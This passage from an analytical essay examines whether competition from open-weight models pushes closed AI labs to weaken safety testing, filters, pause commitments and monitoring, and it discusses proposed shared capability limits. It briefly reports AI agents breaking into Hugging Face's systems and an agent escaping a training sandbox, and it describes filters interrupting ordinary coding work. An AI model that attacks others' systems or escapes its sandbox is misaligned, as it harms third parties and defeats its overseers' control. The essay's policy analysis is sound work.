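| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and in these cases so does adding a third team. More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2.

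These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real AI labs. But the model is useful for showing how sensible teams can reach an outcome none of them wanted.

### An open-weight follower in the race

The version of the race model in which capabilities are public fits open-weight developers quite well. Anyone can test their AI models, so a closed lab knows how close they are. In this version, the leader becomes less careful as a follower narrows the gap, even if the follower never wins.

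Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't fit in other ways. It assumes a single race with one prize, whereas closed labs compete for a few months of sales at a time. A developer that publishes its weights can end a closed lab's monopoly on some ability but can't take over the monopoly, because other companies can sell the same model. The closed lab can also download the model and study it. Losing to an open-weight developer should therefore harm a closed lab less than losing to another closed lab, which means a lower e in their model.

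The model also sets each team's capability independently of the others'. If Chinese developers learn a lot from Claude's outputs, a slowdown at Anthropic would slow them too, and Anthropic would lose less of its lead than the model predicts. Only the winner's safety matters in the model, but in reality an AI hacking model with no working safeguards can do harm even if it arrives second.

Timing gives a rough idea of which rivals a closed lab could lose ground to by testing its models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind, so two more weeks of testing would use up about 11% of a closed lab's lead over them. OpenAI and Anthropic together release a model every 51 days on average, and two weeks is 27% of that interval.

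Competition from open-weight models could lead a closed lab to test its models for less time, weaken their safeguards, spend less on safety work, or decide that holding a model back is pointless once the public has an equivalent.

### Shorter testing

Closed labs release models much more often than they used to. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average interval between releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 in the reasoning era, and then to 51. The wait between training and release may also have shrunk, from 218 days for GPT-4 to possibly 114 for Fable 5.

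This is weak evidence of hasty testing. A lab with more staff can test several models at once, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. A wait of 114 days also includes work unrelated to safety, such as preparing the chips to serve customers. Two models are too few to show a trend, especially when one of the dates is a guess.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that labs also release models frequently because they have to raise enormous sums and use a stream of small improvements to keep investors interested. The number of days safety testers had with each finished model would be much better evidence than release dates.

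### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

The clearest change is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

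Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic attributes this split to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not happened yet.

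In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. First, tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high. A long laboratory trial gives better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

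Only part of this is about rivals, but Anthropic's representatives emphasized them more elsewhere. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. He thinks blaming competitive pressure is oversimplified but not wrong.

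Anthropic also says it introduced its existing ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. So it dropped the commitment because it was worried about the safeguards it expected to need later, not because its current ones had become too expensive.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The new policy replaces the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, nonbinding published goals, and three promises that depend on what competitors do. The two strongest promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

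If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safety measures and will delay until it does. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

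An open-weight developer could release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so Anthropic could say that a competitor will have a similar model "soon". A single developer would also break the condition that all competitors are careful if it published a highly capable model without working safeguards. But OpenAI would usually end Anthropic's lead before Moonshot did. Anthropic itself also decides whether the conditions hold. According to its own list, it had published three newer versions of the policy by the end of May.

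### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar idea into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework rates dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology as High or Critical. Models with High ability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with Critical ability also need them during development.

A section on marginal risk covers the case where another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information showing that they are.

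Fortune (2025) described the change as a willingness to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that experts were split over the new framework. The framework is narrower, since it requires some safeguards in every case. But open-weight models make the last condition very easy to meet, because almost any filter is more protective than refusals that anyone can remove.

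The condition about overall risk is harder to meet. A criminal who can already run Kimi K3.1 Pro gains little from a closed model with the same hacking ability and a weaker filter, but could gain a lot from a closed model that is better at hacking. The clause therefore gives OpenAI much more reason to loosen safeguards on models that open-weight ones have caught up with than on frontier models.

When OpenAI's safety advisers make ordinary judgements about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The clause's three conditions do not apply to these judgements, so a strong open-weight model could lower the standard without OpenAI announcing a change.

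Anthropic can use a similar argument but must follow more procedure. If it justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models already make the risk unavoidable, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what part the argument played in the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) must all approve.

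Both labs' rules therefore allow them to argue that withholding a model is pointless once an equivalent is public. Neither has visibly used this argument to release an unfiltered hacking model. Anthropic still restricts Mythos, although K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos 5 in the British government's tests. Those results appeared only in December, so it is too early to say whether the restrictions will last.

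### What filters cost Claude Fable

The filters on Fable, the public version of Mythos, may reduce its measured performance. In the footnotes to K3's launch results, Moonshot AI reports that Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in SWE Marathon, a coding test, and that this may have lowered its score. A fallback presumably means that a less capable model takes over when a filter flags a request. Moonshot also found that 10% of the tasks in its own coding test triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's "cyber guard".

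Suppose Fable would have solved 60% of the affected tasks and its replacement solved 40%. With 35% of all tasks affected, the overall score would fall by 7 points.

Moonshot sells a competing model and doesn't explain what triggered the fallbacks. It also changed the test's graphics-chip tasks to suit its own hardware. So the 35% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary programmers are interrupted, and it predates Fable 5.1 and 5.2. But it shows that a filter meant to stop attackers can interrupt normal programming, probably because looking for a bug resembles looking for a security flaw.

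Open-weight models put a pressure on closed labs' safety filters that other closed models don't. A programmer whose work keeps setting off Fable's filter may have the same trouble with GPT, but can switch to K3, which hardly refuses anything. Hugging Face did something similar when it turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack. Anthropic could respond by weakening its filters or by making them more accurate, which would help both safety and sales. It says it has already developed more accurate filters for biological and chemical weapons.

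### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI accepted delays as well as inconvenience. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and on August 7 it decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, as was much of the other work on Astra.

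It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A lab that cared only about winning would not have paused, especially within weeks of K3's release. But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause, because its agents had attacked another company and its own framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The pauses also don't seem to have delayed it much, since it still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

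According to the August post, before the attack OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs and evaluations with models at least as capable as Sol. Haste may have caused the earlier gap, but OpenAI may simply have misjudged where the danger was.

### Money for safety work

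OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Companies in a price war can easily resent costs like this, because customers don't notice them. If Z.ai's API cost 20% more to serve, for example, its margin would fall from about 25% to 10%.

So far OpenAI has added safety spending while lowering prices, cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Sol three days after it announced the extra monitoring. But monitoring is only one kind of safety spending, and outsiders can't tell whether either lab's total safety budget has kept up with its revenue. Closed labs are also still growing quickly, so their behavior now doesn't show what they would do if open-weight models took enough customers to force cuts.

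### Is the pressure from open weights or from other closed labs?

The timing of closed labs' rule changes doesn't fit very well with open-weight models being the main cause. If they were, closed labs should have loosened their rules soon after strong open-weight releases.

| Date | What the lab did | Open-weight models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI added its clause on rivals | DeepSeek-R1 had been out for three months |
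| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause | About four months behind closed models |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announced a pause and more monitoring | K3's weights had been out for three weeks |
| November 2026 | OpenAI proposed shared limits | K3.1 Pro's weights had been out for nearly four weeks |

R1 may have influenced OpenAI's clause, but the clause applies equally to closed rivals. Anthropic dropped its commitment five months before K3, and its explanations refer to competitors and other developers in general. After K3 and K3.1 Pro, OpenAI tightened its safeguards and called for limits. Four events are too few to settle the question, and the attack on Hugging Face explains the August pause better than pressure from any competitor does.

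In their own statements, the labs also attribute the competitive pressure mainly to one another. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). According to The Decoder, they warned that the leading companies believe they will soon automate AI research, and that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement.

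The reference to countries could include China's open-weight developers. But the race to automate AI research is mainly between labs with many chips, and those with the most are American and mostly closed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which labs may fall behind if they slow down and may lose control of their models if they don't.

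Labs have an interest in making these statements, since blaming competitors gives them an excuse for their own decisions and a rule that restrained everyone would protect whoever is ahead. Still, the statements agree with the dates. A lab's speed probably depends more on other closed labs, while its customers' tolerance for filtering depends more on open-weight models.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

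If no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, the obvious remedy is for labs to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way out of a dangerous race. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

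OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model might give each correct token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Since better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a perplexity that labs agree not to go below.

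OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also gave OpenAI's own results. Altman and Brockman add that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they don't say where this limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

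Pachocki admits that publishing the figures tells competitors more about OpenAI's position. In the racing model, this could be dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. Each lab already knows its own capability, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns of the earlier table. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, making everything public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. With an enmity of 1, it makes no difference, and if skill matters more than in that table, it raises the risk. Sharing results is therefore safest between labs that already trust each other to some extent.

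### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

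But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and a complete system would need to make up for them. He notes that loss measures only the pretrained model and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning added about 14 points to MiMo-V2.6-Pro's DeepSWE score, and a limit on pretraining loss would not have prevented any of that gain.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of models' progress comes from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed labs, a limit on perplexity would only halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly,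 since labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

### What if open-weight developers stay outside?

Based on Ivanov's estimate, a limit among closed labs would keep them ahead for roughly eight months, or six to sixteen months across his range. Epoch AI's four-month gap is worth 8 points on its index, so closed models gain about 2 points a month. If a limit cut that pace to 52%, or about 1 point a month, and open-weight developers outside the agreement kept gaining 2, the gap would shrink by about 1 point a month. If closed labs stopped improving altogether, open-weight developers would catch up in four months.

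That calculation is probably too pessimistic if followers depend on leaders. A developer that trains on Claude's outputs has less to learn from when Claude improves slowly, and American chip restrictions may also hold Chinese labs back. It would be about right if most of Moonshot's progress is its own. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of that progress is its own, so closed labs can't know how much time they would gain.

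Moonshot's policy of not publishing weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability might help a little. If closed models were limited, that frontier would stop advancing, and Moonshot's models would have to stop there too if the company kept its word. But the policy covers only hacking, and Moonshot measures that ability itself.

Checking open-weight developers would be easier than getting them to agree. When a developer publishes the pretrained version of its model, anyone can measure its perplexity, whereas outsiders have to trust a closed lab's figure or rely on an inspector with access to check it. The test text would have to be new to every model, because a model that had seen it in training would score too well.

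Governments have more influence than the labs over developers that refuse to join. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on capability. Such a law could stop American companies from hosting an open-weight model that exceeded the limit, and its developer would lose customers and revenue, but people in other countries could still download the model. That might be enough if the limit is meant to keep customers from leaving careful labs, but keeping dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands would require China to take part.
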